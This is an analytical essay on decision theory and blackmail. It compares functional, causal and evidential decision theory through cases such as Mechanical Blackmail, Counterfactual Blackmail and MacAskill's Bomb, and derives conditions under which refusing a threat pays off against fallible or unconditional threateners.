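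One proposal is for the agent to suppose that he uses a different function, which is at least possible. But the blackmailer is predicting the function he actually uses, so he would also have to suppose that she predicts as if that function behaved like the imagined one. This brings back the impossible supposition that his actual function behaves differently than it does.

Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, doubts that anyone has a good model of supposing the impossible. In mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that a target's function outputs "pay" would imply both that the blackmailer would threaten him and that she would leave him alone.

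*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a version of UDT that lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and searches for a proof that one of its policies leads to the best, then to the next best, and so on. In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The agent finds no proof that paying leads to losing nothing, because an agent that pays gets threatened. It does find a proof that refusing does, because the copy that the researcher studies would refuse too, so the agent refuses.

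The method can fail when applied to a simple program that always outputs "Low". One can easily prove that this program never outputs "Medium". Because a false statement implies everything, one can then also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", the best possible outcome follows. The method may therefore recommend "Medium" even if "High" is the best choice. An agent that uses the method on itself avoids this problem. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, so no such proof can exist if the mathematics is consistent. But the method requires a way to tell whether any given statement has a proof, which no ordinary computer has, and it works poorly when outcomes are uncertain.

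Schwarz also worries that the suppositions FDT requires can make a person's probabilities incoherent. Someone who supposes that his function outputs "pay" must remain certain of basic arithmetic, or he could not calculate anything. But basic arithmetic may entail that the function outputs "refuse". He would then be certain of some premises but not of what follows from them, which breaks the ordinary laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is covered by a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will want to maximise expected utility. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes suppositions leave a person's probabilities coherent, an assumption FDT may violate.

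Supposing that FDT outputs "pay" for this problem also means supposing that every follower of FDT who has ever faced it pays. Schwarz asks whether the agent may hold fixed what FDT outputs for other problems. If not, FDT could recommend an act in one situation because a different act has advantages in another.

Schwarz also points out an oddity in FDT, which counts refusing as the better choice by looking at a situation in which the target doesn't refuse. If the target's procedure outputs "refuse", the blackmailer never threatens him, so he has nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that FDT cannot be a version of CDT with an unusual view of what would happen if the target refused, because any situation in which he refused would have to include a threat. FDT's question has to be about the procedure's output, and Schwarz recommends that its defenders say so plainly.

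Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that FDT's suppositions make no sense by arguing that CDT has the same difficulty. If a person's behaviour is fully determined, he can really perform only one act, yet a follower of CDT must still imagine himself performing others. But CDT's difficulty is smaller, because a world in which the target pays, though different from the actual one, need not break any law of logic. Schwarz adds that a causal theorist who imagines a different act can also imagine the decision procedure giving a different result.

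Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its being false may turn out to be impossible. This comparison helps only while a follower of FDT doesn't know whether he will refuse. Once he has worked out that he will, considering paying means supposing something he knows to be impossible, which a mathematician who is unsure about a conjecture isn't doing. They argue more convincingly that he doesn't need a theory of all impossible suppositions, only a way to judge how one predictor's forecast would change. People seem able to do this when they think about how others expect them to behave.

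*Cheating Death in Damascus* takes a similar position. It admits that there is no full theory of such suppositions, and that FDT also needs an account of when two procedures are similar enough to count. A real blackmailer has only a rough idea of how the target thinks, so her reasoning at best approximates the target's. The paper argues that the familiar problems can be settled without these theories, because copies of the same function would change together on any acceptable account. Isaacs and Levinstein rely on FDT's verdicts in the same way, but allow that critics may say FDT uses the wrong counterfactuals or rests on bad metaphysics.

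Schwarz suggests a simpler repair, in which the target supposes that he is the kind of agent who pays in this situation, or the kind who refuses. Both suppositions are possible, since there are agents of each kind. This seems to be enough for the Mechanical Blackmail, because the blackmailer has studied this particular target and would have predicted something different if he had been a different kind of agent. It is less clear that the repair works in Retro Blackmail, where the agent would also have to suppose that its original code was different, or for a person whose twin reasons exactly as he does but has no contact with him. The argument for refusing an ordinary conditional blackmailer therefore doesn't need impossible suppositions, although FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it does require them.

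## What if the threatener makes mistakes, or threatens everyone?

A threatener who predicts perfectly never threatens a refuser, so refusing does the refuser no harm. If the threatener sometimes misjudges people, or threatens them whether or not they will give in, a refuser will receive some threats and suffer the harm each time. Refusing may still be the better policy, but only if it prevents enough threats to outweigh that harm.

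### The condition for refusing

Let d be the demand and h the harm to the target if he refuses. Let qP be the chance that a payer receives a threat, and qR the chance that a refuser does. A payer's expected loss is qP × d, because he pays whenever a threat comes. A refuser's expected loss is qR × h. Refusing is therefore the better policy exactly when

qR × h < qP × d.

Equivalently, qR/qP must be less than d/h. For example, if the harm is five times the demand, refusers must receive fewer than a fifth as many threats as payers.

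A follower of CDT can use this condition too, but only before a threat arrives, when he is deciding whether to buy a bet like Schelling's that the threatener would learn about. He should pay at most the difference between the two expected losses for the bet. A follower of FDT keeps using the condition after a threat arrives.

Yudkowsky and Soares work out what FDT recommends when the mechanical blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. She always threatens payers, and there is a 0.09% chance that she will wrongly expect a refuser to pay. A payer always loses $1,000, while a refuser has a 0.09% chance of losing $1,000,000, which averages $900, so FDT recommends refusing.

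They add that a follower of FDT would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but this figure must be a slip. An error rate of 0.011% is lower than 0.09%, and would cost a refuser only $110 on average. Both policies cost $1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%, so paying is better only above that rate. They may have meant 0.11%, which would cost a refuser $1,100.

Even at 0.09%, refusing saves only $100 on average, so a small change in the blackmailer's other habits could make paying the better policy. For example, if she overlooked one payer in five but misjudged refusers no more often than before, a payer's expected loss would fall to $800, which is less than a refuser's.

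Refusing is still the better policy at much higher error rates when the demand is close to the harm. In Counterfactual Blackmail, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the demand is $100 million, which is two thirds of the harm if the harm is exactly $150 million. If the researcher threatened every payer and 40% of refusers, a refuser would lose $60 million on average, less than the $100 million a payer would lose.

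The researcher in that case is very risk averse, so he would probably leave many payers alone too. Suppose he is confident enough to threaten only 5% of payers and 1% of refusers. A payer then loses $5 million on average and a refuser $1.5 million, so refusing is better. At the same rates in the Mechanical Blackmail, a payer would lose $50 on average and a refuser $10,000, so paying would be better.

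If the threatener is equally good at recognising payers and refusers, we can describe her by a single number, the probability p that she predicts a target correctly. Suppose that paying Stormy would cost Donald 1 unit and that exposing her would cost him 9. If he is a payer, she threatens him with probability p, and he loses p on average. If he is a refuser, she threatens him with probability 1 − p, and he loses 9(1 − p). Refusing is better when 9(1 − p) is less than p, which means when p is above 90%. For any demand and harm, p must be above h/(h + d):

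| Demand | Harm | d/h | Refusing is better if her accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% | 60% |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | 20% | 83.3% |
| 1 unit | 9 units | 11.1% | 90% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that problems like Newcomb's arise only with perfect predictors. They give the example of programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether an artificial agent will cooperate with them. That accuracy would be more than enough to make refusing the better policy in Counterfactual Blackmail. But in Mechanical Blackmail, with a predictor that accurate, a target who refused to pay would lose $100,000 on average, while one who paid would lose $900.

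How carefully a threatener checks his targets depends partly on how common refusers are. If only one agent in a hundred would refuse, a researcher who cared about average gains could deploy the virus against all of them without checking and make $97.5 million per agent. If half would refuse, he would lose $25 million per agent that way, so he would have to find out which ones would pay. Refusing may therefore give an agent little protection when nearly everyone else pays.

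### A demand for one dollar

In Schwarz's example, the threatened harm is enormous compared with the demand. The target has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it secret by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse, and he interprets FDT as recommending refusal.

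In October 2022 a reader called James objected, in a comment on Schwarz's post, that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. James thought the example was persuasive because of the ratio between the demand and the harm. People are much more willing to refuse a demand for $99,000 backed by $100,000 of harm than a demand for $1 backed by the same harm. FDT can also treat the two demands differently. Under the condition for refusing, it recommends refusing the $99,000 demand if refusers receive fewer than 99% as many threats as payers, but refusing the $1 demand only if they receive fewer than one threat for every 100,000 that payers receive.

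Suppose that ruin is as bad for Schwarz's target as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer threatens every payer. If she also threatens one refuser in 10,000, refusing costs $100 on average and paying costs $1, so FDT recommends paying. If she instead threatens one in ten million, refusing costs ten cents on average, so FDT recommends refusing, even when the target has been threatened and could avoid ruin by paying $1.

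Schwarz replied that FDT might recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but that it would still recommend refusing in a possible case where she is highly reliable. He is right, because however small the demand is, refusing is the better policy if the error rate is below d/h, and we can stipulate such a rate. James's objection shows that Schwarz's example is incomplete without an error rate, but it does not remove the disagreement.

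The possibility that the blackmailer makes mistakes or threatens everyone makes the disagreement much less likely to come up in practice. To be 95% confident that she threatens fewer than one refuser in a million, a target would need to know of about three million refusers, none of whom she had threatened. He would also have to be nearly certain that she cares whether people pay. If he thought there was even a one in 10,000 chance that she threatens everyone, refusing would cost him at least $100 on average.

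The size of a demand is evidence of how much the blackmailer would lose if the target refused. A blackmailer who would lose $1,000,000 would need to be at least 99.9999% sure of payment before a $1 demand was worth making. Someone who demands $1 therefore probably has little to lose by carrying out the threat, and so has little reason to avoid people who refuse. Real people who are threatened with ruin unless they pay $1 should nearly always pay, whichever of these theories they follow, if they believe that paying will end the matter.

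### Threateners who threaten everyone

An unconditional threatener makes the threat whatever she expects the target to do. She may be acting out of spite, or sending the same message to thousands of people she knows nothing about. qP and qR are then equal, so refusing is the better policy only if the harm h is smaller than the demand d.

All the main theories therefore recommend paying her whenever payment would prevent a harm greater than the demand. A follower of CDT or EDT compares the harm with the demand, as he would with any threat that has arrived. A follower of FDT does the same, because nothing he could decide would have changed whether she threatened him. Both of Gauthier's theories also recommend paying, because a disposition or commitment to refuse unconditional threateners brings only losses.

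In the example of a $10,000 demand backed by $50,000 of harm, refusing someone who threatens everyone costs $40,000 more than paying each time. Refusing doesn't deter her, though it might deter other people who hear about it.

Paying may not prevent the harm, since the threatener might do it anyway, and she might also be bluffing. If paying reduces the chance of the harm by s, paying an unconditional threatener is worthwhile only if s × h is greater than d. With a demand of $10,000 and a harm of $50,000, paying has to reduce the chance of the harm by more than 20 percentage points. If there is only a 15% chance that the threatener will carry out the threat, refusing costs at most $7,500 on average, which is less than the demand. The target should then refuse, but only because the threatener is probably bluffing.

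The condition for refusing also assumes that someone who receives no threat suffers no harm. This is false in the case of the journalist who will sell Donald's secret to a newspaper unless he pays her $1,000. If he were known to refuse, she would sell the secret without making the demand, so he does better as a payer if keeping the secret is worth more than $1,000 to him.

The rule "never give in to blackmail" requires a way to tell what counts as blackmail. Vladimir Nesov, in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, asks whether the word names a basic concept in decision theory or just a class of situations that people have learned to disapprove of. He observes that people treat doing nothing as the default and compare other plans with it. A customer gains nothing by refusing to pay an electricity company that would cut him off however well known he was for refusing, even though the company's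 policy might look like a threat by that standard. A target can decide what to do without settling whether the demand is blackmail if he knows how being someone who refuses would change the chances of both the threat and the harm.

### A mixture of threateners

Most people who might be threatened don't know which kind of threatener they will meet. Suppose a share u of the threats received by someone who gives in come from unconditional threateners, and the rest from conditional threateners who never err. Someone who refuses receives only the unconditional threats. For every threat the first person receives, that person loses d and the second loses u × h on average, so refusing is better only when u is less than d/h.

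With a $10,000 demand and $50,000 of harm, refusing is the better policy if fewer than one in five of these threats would have come anyway. The limit is two in three in Counterfactual Blackmail, but only one in a thousand in Mechanical Blackmail. Even a few spiteful or careless blackmailers would therefore make paying the better policy at the stakes Yudkowsky and Soares chose for Mechanical Blackmail.

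If conditional threateners sometimes make mistakes, unconditional threats must be rarer for refusing to be better. When they wrongly threaten a share e of refusers, u + (1 − u) × e must be less than d/h. If d/h is 20% and e is 5%, u must be below about 16%, instead of 20%. In the Mechanical Blackmail, where d/h is 0.1%, an error rate of 0.09% means u must be below about 0.01%, or one threat in 10,000.

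The share u is a proportion of threats, not of threateners, and unconditional threateners may make far more threats because they spend no time choosing targets. Suppose one blackmailer in a hundred is unconditional and sends a payer 50 demands, while the other 99 send him one each. About a third of the 149 demands he receives are then unconditional. If each demand is for $10,000 and backed by a threat of $50,000 in harm, he loses less by paying them all than by refusing them all, even though 99% of the blackmailers would leave a refuser alone.

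### What a refuser can infer from a threat

If conditional threateners never err, anyone who threatens a refuser must be unconditional. If they sometimes err, the refuser can calculate the chance that the sender is unconditional. Suppose u is 10% and e is 5%. Of every 1,000 threats that would reach a payer, 100 are unconditional and would reach a refuser too. The other 900 come from conditional threateners, who misjudge 5% of refusers, so 45 of these would reach a refuser by mistake. A refuser would therefore receive 145 threats, of which 100, or 69%, are unconditional, compared with only 10% for a payer.

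A refuser can treat a threat as evidence that the sender would probably have threatened him whether or not he was expected to pay, but only if he will not pay as a result. Paying is the best response to such an unconditional threatener, so he might take this evidence as a reason to pay. But someone who reasons this way whenever he receives a threat is a payer. Conditional threateners who can predict his reasoning will threaten him too, so receiving a threat is no longer evidence that the sender is unconditional.

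Under FDT, the target therefore cannot treat a threat as an exception just because it arrived. If the demand is $10,000 and the harm is $50,000, a refuser who faces this mixture of threateners loses $7,250 on average for every $10,000 that a payer loses. Refusing is still the better policy, even though more than two thirds of the threats he receives are ones that refusing could not have prevented.

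Other evidence about the sender can be useful, provided it doesn't depend on how the target would respond. An email addressed to "Dear customer" that gets his name and job wrong probably comes from someone who has made no prediction about him. If he could always recognise unconditional threats, his best policy would be to pay them and refuse the rest. Suppose again that u is 10%, and that conditional threateners never err. For every threat that a payer would receive, this policy costs $1,000 on average, compared with $5,000 for refusing everything and $10,000 for paying everything.

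But the selective policy gives conditional threateners a reason to imitate unconditional ones. A blackmailer who has studied the target can still address her letter to "Dear customer" so that it looks like a mass mailing. If a share m of conditional threateners can get away with this, the target's average loss is $1,000 plus $9,000 × m, and he does better refusing everyone once m is above about 44%. If all of them could do it, he would lose as much as someone who always pays. MacIntosh's ideal agent, who wants to refuse only people whom a refusal could have deterred, would have the same problem.

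The target is safer if he relies on signs that are hard to fake, such as proof that thousands of strangers received the same demand at the same moment. Even then, a threatener might really start threatening people whether or not they are known to give in, because she expects this to get her paid. That is a harder problem than a threatener who only pretends to do so.

FDT's recommendation can also depend on what the threatener considered when she made her forecast. Suppose the mechanical blackmailer correctly predicts that a target would refuse to pay if he received an ordinary letter, but then starts the program by accident and encloses a note explaining the accident. If she never considered how he would respond to a letter with such a note, his response to it had no influence on her, and FDT recommends paying. If she encloses the note in every letter and predicts how people will respond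 to it, he faces the original case, and FDT recommends refusing. In the comments on the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a reader makes a similar point about another case, arguing that the right choice under a policy-level theory depends on whether the predictor's simulation of the agent saw what the agent now sees.

### Why the kind of mistake matters

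Another reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that a follower of CDT who has received a threat doesn't need to know how the threatener chose him, but a follower of FDT does. He must know how she makes her predictions and why they sometimes fail, not just how accurate they are overall.

Suppose 99.95% of people pay blackmailers, and a blackmailer assumes everyone will pay. She is right 99.95% of the time but wrong about every refuser, so refusing gives no protection, even though her overall accuracy sounds high enough to make refusing worthwhile in the Mechanical Blackmail. When Schwarz calls his blackmailer extremely reliable, a follower of FDT needs to ask how reliable she is about people who would refuse.

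He also needs to know whether her errors are random. She might threaten 10% of refusers because an assistant sends some letters without consulting her. Every refuser then runs the same 10% risk of being threatened, and with $10,000 demanded and $50,000 at stake, refusing is the better policy for all of them. But she might instead threaten the 10% who have a timid manner, because it makes her think they will pay. A timid man who knows this about her should pay, since for him qR is close to 100%.

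Some threateners respond to a trait that is only correlated with how people decide, like the blackmailer who threatens owners of expensive cars. MacAskill notes that a predictor could do better than chance in Newcomb's problem just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. He argues that most realistic predictors are like this, and that FDT would therefore usually recommend taking both boxes.

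A blackmailer could use the same method. Suppose that 95% of the English pay and 95% of Scots refuse, and that she threatens every English person and no Scots. If there are equal numbers of each, she threatens 95% of payers and only 5% of refusers. But an English person receives the threat whether he is a payer or a refuser, and a Scot receives no threat either way. With a $10,000 demand and $50,000 of harm, an English person therefore loses $40,000 more by refusing, even though the overall figures seem to favour refusing.

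To apply the condition correctly, a follower of FDT must therefore take qP to be the chance that he himself would receive a threat if his decision procedure led him to pay, and qR to be the chance if it led him to refuse. He cannot infer these chances from how often payers and refusers receive threats, because something other than the decision may explain why one group is threatened more often.

MacAskill considers this a serious problem for FDT. He thinks the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method. For threats, though, it seems right that the answer depends on the method. An English refuser who knows that the blackmailer looks only at nationality has no reason to think that refusing protects him, so someone who favored refusing because refusers are left alone should no longer favor it here.

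Abram Demski, a researcher who defends theories like FDT, suggests in his comments on MacAskill's essay that such traits may not be wholly separate from how people decide. For example, perhaps 10% of Scots choose as they do because they read a certain fairy tale as children. If one of them imagines choosing differently, he may have to imagine the rest of the group doing so too. But the group may be too small to change the predictor's forecast. In the English example, if a tenth of the population paid for the same reason as the target and they all refused instead, about 85% would still pay, and the blackmailer would probably keep threatening them.

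MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction. If the blackmailer's method improved gradually, from checking nationality to modelling each target's reasoning, FDT would at some point suddenly switch from paying to refusing. Demski answers that every theory based on expected value has such switches, because a tiny change in value can make a different option best.

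This answer works only if a forecast can depend partly on the target's decision. Suppose the blackmailer models an Englishman's reasoning perfectly in a share w of cases and otherwise looks only at his nationality. If he would refuse to pay, she threatens him with probability 1 − w, so refusing is better when w is above 80%. At 79%, refusing costs $10,500 on average, and at 81% it costs $9,500, compared with $10,000 for paying. The recommendation therefore switches at a point where the two options cost nearly the same. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a predictor's imperfections weaken the dependence without eliminating it. If a forecast had to depend on the decision completely or not at all, a trivial change in the blackmailer's method could change the expected cost of refusing from $50,000 to nothing, and MacAskill's objection would be much stronger.

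Demski's more general principle is that every statement of a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. A causal theorist need not accept this for someone who already has the letter, but it is fair to require it of anyone who applies a policy-level theory. Without that history, FDT gives no definite recommendation about a fallible blackmailer.

FDT's advice to a target with a record of paying depends on what the threatener learned from that record. MacAskill mentions that a predictor might also use past behaviour instead of a model of the agent's reasoning. If the threatener only counts the target's past payments, and he has since changed how he makes decisions, her forecast does not depend on how he decides now. FDT then recommends paying, as it does for the Englishman. If she uses the record to work out how he reasons, and he still reasons that way, her forecast does depend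 on it, and he again has to compare qR × h with qP × d.

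## Can refusing be rational once the threat has arrived?

The strongest objection to refusing on policy grounds is that once the target has the letter, any reputation or policy that might have kept it away has already failed. Schwarz presses this objection with the $1 demand. FDT, as he reads it, recommends accepting ruin because people who refuse are unlikely to receive such demands, and he asks how that is even relevant to somebody who has received one. His blackmailer is extremely reliable but fallible, so a refuser could still receive the demand. The target will also never face another such choice, so refusing deters nobody.

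Schwarz admits this is not much of an argument. He thinks refusing is insane, Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational, and neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. Defenders of refusal have several replies to the objection, some of which depend much more on perfect prediction than others.

### A letter no refuser could receive

In January 2019 a reader of Schwarz's post argued that its examples are logically impossible. If the blackmailer never errs and writes only to people who will pay, the reader said, it is contradictory to suppose that someone gets her letter and refuses, so it makes no sense to ask how badly that person would do. The reader added that anyone who gets the letter can be certain they will not follow FDT.

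This shows that no follower of FDT is ever ruined by a perfect blackmailer. But it doesn't help someone who has already received the blackmail letter. He will pay, because the blackmailer correctly predicted that he would, and the reply gives him no reason to wish he would refuse.

Schwarz answered that he had meant all his cases to involve predictors who can err, and if they can err, a refuser can get a letter. A defender of FDT might try to save the reply by treating correct and mistaken forecasts as separate cases. Suppose that 0.09% of the time, the mechanical blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. When she forecasts correctly, no refuser gets a letter, and when she errs, refusing loses $999,000 more than paying. But a target who holds the letter and is about to refuse can tell that she has erred, which leaves only the case where refusing is disastrous. He can justify refusing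 only by giving her correct forecasts the 99.91% weight they had before the letter came. That may be the right thing to do, but it no longer relies on the claim that a refuser can't get a letter.

### The target as part of the forecast

If a threatener predicts the target's response by simulating him, she has to show the simulation the threatening letter too. If the simulation is detailed enough to have experiences, someone who seems to be reading the letter can't tell whether he is the real target or the simulation. If he is the simulation, the threatener hasn't yet decided whether to make the threat, and his refusal can still prevent it.

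Cooper and colleagues show how this thought can lead a follower of CDT to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If he thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated, there is a 50% chance that taking one box will cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it and a 50% chance that it will cost him $1,000. Taking one box is better by $499,500 on average. The reasoning also works with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Suppose she tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. The agent's chance of being the simulation is then either a quarter or a third, depending on how one counts copies of oneself, which philosophers disagree about. Either way, taking one box is better by at least $249,000 on average.

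The reply is weaker for threats, because the stakes are the other way round. In Newcomb's problem the simulation's choice affects $1,000,000 and the real agent's choice only $1,000. In the Mechanical Blackmail the real target has $999,000 at stake, and the effect of the simulation's choice depends on what the real target would do with a letter:

| What the real target would do | Gain from refusing, if the reader is the simulation | Cost of refusing, if the reader is real |
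|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |

Suppose the letter's reader follows CDT and cares about the real target's money. If he expects the real target to pay, then both the target and the simulation will see a letter, and he is equally likely to be either. Refusing would save $1,000 if he is the simulation but lose $999,000 if he is real, so he pays. If he expects the real target to refuse, a perfect blackmailer will never send a real letter, so he must be the simulation, and he refuses to save the real target $1,000,000. Both expectations are self-confirming. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, CDT with suitable beliefs about who one is can endorse the policy that was best in advance. But CDT can also endorse a worse policy, such as paying in this case. The simulation reply therefore allows a follower of CDT to refuse,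 but gives a habitual payer no reason to start refusing.

The blackmailer's mistakes make little difference to this. If she misreads a refusing simulation 0.09% of the time, a reader who expects to refuse will think there is about a 0.09% chance that he is the real target, and will still refuse.

More seriously, the reply needs a simulation that could wonder who it is. Neal argues that only a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate a person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, such a simulation would be conscious, and Neal agrees that CDT then recommends taking one box. But predictors that could exist today would rely on statistical patterns. Stormy expects Donald to pay because paying is better for him, and she can work that out without creating a conscious simulation of him. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent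 might identify with any forecast that is sure to match his choice, even if nobody ran a simulation. This seems implausible when the forecast is just a word on a slip of paper.

The reply also assumes that the simulation is unselfish. A reader commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* pointed out that a selfish simulation would expect to vanish as soon as it had chosen, so its choice would make no difference to it. A selfish person who didn't know whether he was simulated would therefore act as if he were real and pay. Another reader answered, correctly, that even a selfish person would have wanted to commit beforehand to refusing, but this person made no such commitment.

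A bolder version of the reply does not involve a simulation. In May 2020 a reader sent Schwarz an argument by dxu, a user of the forum LessWrong, that the person in the example might be merely hypothetical. According to dxu, the person's decision determines whether he is real. If he pays, he is almost certainly real, and if he refuses, he is probably a counterfactual person in a world that never came about. Schwarz replied, "I am sure that I am the real version of myself," and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant but did not agree that it was relevant to rational choice.

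Schwarz is right to reject the literal claim. People can wonder whether their minds are running on a computer, but they must exist to wonder about anything. If dxu meant only that refusers seldom receive letters, Schwarz had already granted that.

### A good bet that lost

The remaining reply accepts that the refuser and the letter are real and that he will be ruined. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a follower of FDT refuses even when she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly, because it is advantageous to be that kind of agent. Any policy that is good on average can still turn out badly. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski compares critics of FDT to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

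This reply doesn't depend on a perfect predictor, so it works well with a fallible one. At an error rate of 0.09%, the odds slightly favour refusing, so a refuser's ruin doesn't show that the policy was a mistake.

But a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas the target can still save $999,000 by paying. He is more like a gambler who sees that he has lost but can still withdraw most of his stake, as nearly everyone would. A defender of FDT can answer that a casino with this rule would never have offered such good odds, just as the blackmailer would not have left the target alone if she had expected him to pay in the end. That explains why, before the dice are thrown, he should want to be unable to withdraw, but not why he should leave his money on the table once he has lost and can still take it back.

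### Bomb

The most extreme version of the objection is MacAskill's case Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would take, and put a bomb in the left box if, and only if, she predicted that you would take the right one. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

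The structure is the same as in Mechanical Blackmail. Paying the $100 corresponds to giving in, burning to the harm, and the predictor sets up the danger only for people she expects to pay. CDT and EDT both recommend the right box. MacAskill points out that FDT recommends the left one, because if your decision procedure selected it, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left out the bomb, and you would save $100. FDT would recommend the right box only if burning to death were at least a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

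MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should satisfy, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what situation you are in and what each option will give you, you should choose the option that gives you the most. MacAskill says that a similar principle for near-certainty would do just as well if, as some philosophers think, no one is ever certain about such things. The principle also rules out refusing in the Mechanical Blackmail, since the target knows that he will lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he doesn't.

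Bomb is a useful test because it lacks some of the usual reasons to refuse a threat. Taking the bomb doesn't defy a bully or keep money from a criminal. If refusing a threat is right purely because refusing is a good policy, then taking the bomb should be right too.

Demski accepts this and defends taking the left box. By the terms of the case, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that people who would take the left box do better than people who would take the right one. The policy is hard to fault when considered in advance, since people run a far greater risk of dying whenever they cross a road to save a few dollars.

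One reader of MacAskill's essay noticed that the case does not specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box. Someone who sees a bomb there then knows that the predictor made her extremely rare mistake and that his response to a bomb did not influence her prediction, so FDT recommends the right box. MacAskill's criticism applies only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

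Another reader remarked that anyone in this position is more likely to have been misled about the predictor than to have witnessed her one failure. If you value your life at $10 million, even FDT recommends the right box when the chance, judged beforehand, that she plants bombs regardless of her prediction is above one in 100,000. Our horror at taking the left box may come partly from such doubts, which we are meant to ignore.

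Even so, Demski's defence does not resolve the difficulty about the casino. The odds are an excellent reason to adopt the policy before seeing the boxes, but someone looking at the bomb can accept everything Demski says about those odds and still ask why he should set it off.

### Should known facts be held fixed?

The two sides disagree about whether a person should hold fixed what he already knows when he compares his options. Schwarz thinks how someone came to face a choice usually doesn't affect what he should choose. On his view, the target knows that the letter has come, so he should consider only what could happen from there. Yudkowsky and Soares think the target should consider the possibility that he would have observed something else if his decision were different.

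One example is the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent who treats the $1,000,000 she can see as settled will take both boxes. A follower of FDT also considers the possibility that the box would have been empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she expects about $990,000 from a procedure that takes only the full box on seeing the money, and $11,000 from a procedure that takes both, so she takes only the full box.

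MacAskill worries that choosing by your earlier beliefs means ignoring what you have learned since. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Your earlier beliefs would seem to tell you to order avocado. Demski replies that the best policy, even by those earlier beliefs, is to order whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. Evaluating policies in advance therefore usually gives the same answer as acting on your current evidence. The answers can differ when what you observe depends on how you would respond to it, such as when a blackmailer writes only to people who will pay.

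Demski also describes the disagreement using game trees, which show every way a game could go. As he understands it, FDT recommends the plan with the best average result over the whole tree. CDT also requires the plan to be best from each point the agent might reach, the same requirement that ruled out the target's plan to refuse in backward induction. Refusing has the best average result, but it fails CDT's requirement because giving in is better once the letter has come.

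One argument against holding known facts fixed is that it can make knowledge harmful. A follower of EDT takes one box when she can't see inside it and both when she can. Before the prediction, she would therefore expect $990,000 from an opaque box and $11,000 from a transparent one, and would pay up to $979,000 to have someone cover the transparent one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT is better in this respect because its followers never need to avoid information in this way. But a follower of CDT takes both boxes whether or not she can see inside, so the argument doesn't count against CDT.

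On the other side, a case that Schwarz worked out with a reader shows how strange it can be to reason as if known facts could vary. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, and he is free to say no. She explains that before paying him she had worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9, which amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Fred already has the $20, so he can keep it all or be left with $11. If he follows FDT, however, he compares the $11 with the $10 he would have received if FDT recommended keeping the money, and he returns the $9. The reasoning is the same as for refusing a blackmailer, even though nobody has threatened Fred and he has broken no promise.

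Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of CDT also have to imagine things that don't happen, such as a reliable predictor being wrong. This comparison seems fair if the predictor is perfect, but CDT has the advantage if the predictor is fallible. A target who follows CDT then has to imagine only a rare mistake, while one who follows FDT has to consider a world without the letter he is holding.

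### A commitment instead of a choice

Some people sympathetic to FDT suggest that it makes more sense as advice about commitment than as a theory of rational choice. Before any threat arrives, a person should commit to doing whatever he would have wanted to bind himself to do. If a threat comes anyway, he refuses because he is committed, even if giving in would then be better for him.

On this view, Schwarz is right that a target who is free to choose afresh should pay, and we need not claim that his decision affects whether the letter came. Yudkowsky and Soares are also right that a sensible person would make himself a refuser as early as possible and would then really refuse, including when the blackmailer has made a mistake.

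MacAskill reaches a similar position from the opposite starting point. He proposes applying CDT to everything we might evaluate, including characters and rules as well as acts. It may then be best to be someone who refuses blackmail, even though each refusal is the wrong act. MacAskill sees no contradiction in this, because the disposition is rational and the act isn't. Parfit said much the same about the captive who died for a coconut.

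A commitment to refuse still has to hold when the threat arrives. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan when her present preferences favour abandoning it. Some rely on the idea that it can be rational not to reconsider. This is plausible when little is at stake, since someone with a rule against paying blackmailers saves himself trouble by not reopening the question every time. It is much less plausible for someone who would be ruined for refusing to pay $1, because a few minutes' thought could save him everything he has. On other arguments, it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to choices one would rather not make. Gauthier's later theory took this approach but did not support refusing a single ruinous threat.

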